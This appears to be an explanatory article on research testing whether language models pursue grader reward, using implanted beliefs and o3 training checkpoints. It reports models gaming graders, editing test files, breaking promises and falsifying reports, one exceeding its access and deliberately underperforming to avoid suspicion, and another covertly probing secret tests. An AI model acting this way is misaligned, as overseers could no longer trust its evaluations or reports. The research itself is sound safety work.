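Giving a model a single new belief would not be enough to test whether it pursues reward. A model that learns that graders like comprehensions might start using them because it assumes users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU law that favoured comprehensions, and adopted them because it concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law.

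To rule this out, the researchers set the grader against a second party and trained two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader preferred a feature *f*, such as double quotes, and that the user preferred the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The grader gap is

gap = *R*(grader prefers *f*, user prefers the opposite) − *R*(grader prefers the opposite, user prefers *f*)

where *R* is the share of programs that contain *f*. Suppose the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is then 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies ignored what they had learned, the gap would be 0, and if both sided with the user it would be negative.

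A strong effect can look small in percentage points when a model already uses a feature nearly all the time. The researchers therefore also compared odds, the probability that a feature appears divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rise from 50% to 90% and a rise from 90% to about 98.8% both multiply the odds by 9, although the first is 40 percentage points and the second is less than 9. The difference in the logarithm of the odds is therefore the same for both.

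To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained separate versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and user on comprehensions was 81 points.

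The method did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training may have been too weak to overcome that. The method still detected that training had moved the model towards users, even where the model continued to favour the grader.

### What changed as o3 trained

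The researchers next applied the test to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairs, three coding features and two opposite beliefs.

They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each other party grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, if at all.

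The comparisons without a grader help rule out the explanation that later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents, since they should then also have become more sensitive to what users or the EU wanted. The researchers also considered other causes, including longer reasoning that might help a model remember the documents, and found none that accounted for the rise.

The increase was strong on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller and sometimes uncertain on programming exercises in a more realistic setting and on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma. The models may seek reward less on those tasks, or they may just recall the documents less often.

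A fixed habit of using double quotes can't explain the grader gap, since the two copies started with the same habits. A goal of writing working code can't easily explain it either, because the code works with either kind of quotes. The remaining explanation is some tendency to act on what a grader prefers. This tendency might still be a habit that training strengthened without the model ever deciding that reward was valuable, but it is general enough that the model's behavior changes when it learns new facts about graders.

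The effect appeared without anyone rewarding the checkpoints during these tests. They acted on an idea of what a grader would like, much as Olds's rats ran the maze before receiving that day's shock. But the choice between two kinds of quotes doesn't show which idea of reward the models were using. An agent would choose the same quotes whether it wanted to get a pass from a real grader, to get a high number in a record, or to do what a grader *would* pass. The test also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

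### Keeping a promise

The same method can test whether honesty depends on what a model thinks is rewarded. In one task, a model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its coding assignment. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of each checkpoint on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

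| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is even larger when measured in odds. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

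The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the belief that graders reward finishing changed its behavior little. The belief that graders reward honesty had a larger effect and nearly stopped the lying. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

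In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote about admitting that it couldn't finish, and questioned whether the grader would pass that answer. It concluded that the unit tests would fail, described its own plan as deception, and carried it out. The researchers chose this transcript too, but the rates do not depend on it.

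A wish to finish the task could explain the 87%, but it should also have led the late checkpoint to break its promise when the grader favored honesty, and the rate there was only 9%. The checkpoint therefore did not value finishing the task regardless of the grader's criteria. One can still say it wanted the task to count as solved, if "solved" means whatever the grader would accept, but that wish is very hard to distinguish from pursuit of reward.

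In a second task, a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators. Changing its belief about the grader again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one. If a model like the late checkpoint behaves honestly in an ordinary safety test, it might stay honest only as long as it thinks honesty is being graded.

### Models that learned to edit their tests

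Højmark and colleagues had an independent check on their method in two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests. Both models had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. If this kind of cheating makes a model care more about its grader, the grader gap should grow.

On short Python problems, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. These measurements fit Redwood Research's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b was quicker to learn to seek reward than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

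The documents in this experiment did not mention editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the model started choosing loops or comprehensions to suit a grader. Training on one kind of cheating apparently strengthened a broader tendency to satisfy graders, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

But this broadening may depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. After training on examples of cheating, OpenAI's gpt-oss models generalised the cheating to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The same training might therefore teach one model a few specific tricks but make another more willing to cheat in general. The strongest evidence that cheating makes models seek reward comes from the gpt-oss family, which seems especially prone to this generalisation.

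### How far the test can be trusted

Højmark and colleagues want to learn about the original model, but training on the documents produces a new one. They assume that the training changed only the intended beliefs, and they did not broadly compare the models before and after. An unnoticed difference between the documents about graders and those about users could also favour one side. That would affect the size of the gap at any one checkpoint more than its growth across checkpoints, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

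The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and mostly from short, simple programming tasks. The researchers could not say whether the results extend to projects lasting days. They also needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed behaviour, so a gap of zero in another model might mean only that the documents had failed. A more capable model might notice that someone had implanted a belief and hide its real preferences.

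The test compared the grader with only three other parties. A model might care more about something the test left out, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the gap does not measure how the released o3 would have behaved.

Whether other released models pursue approval in this way is disputed. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that the apparent success-seeking of Claude Opus is more like an overpowering urge. It reports that it is easy to get Opus to recognise that users dislike this behaviour but nearly impossible to get it to stop. This would be expected of a habit, since even a model that wanted to please a naive judge should change its behaviour once it learned what the judge disliked.

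In reply, one of the researchers behind the grader test pointed to its results and asked what would count as convincing evidence that models adapt to graders. The reply is strong for the o3 checkpoints, which changed their behavior when their beliefs changed. It explains less about Opus, because the researchers did not run this test on it. Opus could have a habit that is hard to change in ordinary use, even if o3's training produced a more flexible tendency.

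### Signs of a grader inside the model

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in its models' activations as well as in their writing. Højmark and colleagues describe the results from the system cards (safety reports) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in May and June 2026.

Early in training, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted its answer to suit. Anthropic also used a monitor that reads activations, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

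For Fable 5, Anthropic trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a property from a network's activations. The probes could distinguish training environments that were easy to exploit from those that were harder. This distinction became stronger during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write out. When the researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

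Awareness alone is consistent with all three explanations. A model can recognise that an environment is easy to exploit and exploit it out of habit, or it can use its knowledge of graders to work out what a vague task requires. The steering result is stronger evidence because it shows that the representation helped Fable 5 earn reward. But thinking about a grader could help a model whether its goal was to solve the task or to earn reward, so the result doesn't show which goal Fable 5 had.

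Some models also act on what a grader might notice. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the Claude Mythos Preview system card in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that only wanted the highest immediate score would have used the correct answers. The model might have expected a lower score to be safer, or been avoiding detection for another reason.

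In another case, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. The model had to gather information before it could exploit the tests, so it did more than repeat a familiar shortcut. Still, one would expect the same behaviour from a model that aimed to pass the tests, whether or not it pursued reward.

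### Turner's predictions

The grader test did not refute Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. His test requires a model to choose between reward without the finished task and the finished task without reward. The late o3 checkpoint's 87% doesn't count towards his 70% threshold because the promise task didn't force that choice. The checkpoint that broke its promise both finished the work and did what it thought the grader wanted.

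The answer of 4 is closer to such a choice, because the model failed the user's request in order to satisfy a grader. But it comes from one selected transcript, and Turner requires reliable choices across varied tasks. He also requires the model to interfere with the reward signal, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. In the tests with quotes and promises, the checkpoints adapted to the grader but did not interfere with its scoring. Editing test files is closer to interference, but Turner would probably count it as finding an unintended way to complete the task.

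These conditions make the prediction hard to refute, because it would still hold if a model chose every action to please its grader but never touched the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues have therefore found evidence of something that Turner's original essay gave reasons to doubt, but they have not found the full reward optimiser that he predicts will not appear.

Turner's second prediction was about where a reward optimiser would get its goal if one appeared. The model might only be imitating the stereotype of clever AIs that seek reward. As evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible, he would accept a replication in a model that had never read about AI, a finding that the behaviour survived after researchers removed the stereotype from the model, or a credible analysis that traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

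The rise across o3's checkpoints shows that something in the training run increased the influence of graders. But o3 had been trained on text about AI and reward before that run, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened an idea that came from the text. Running the grader test on a model trained without such text would help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the text, although the test documents would have to explain what a grader is.
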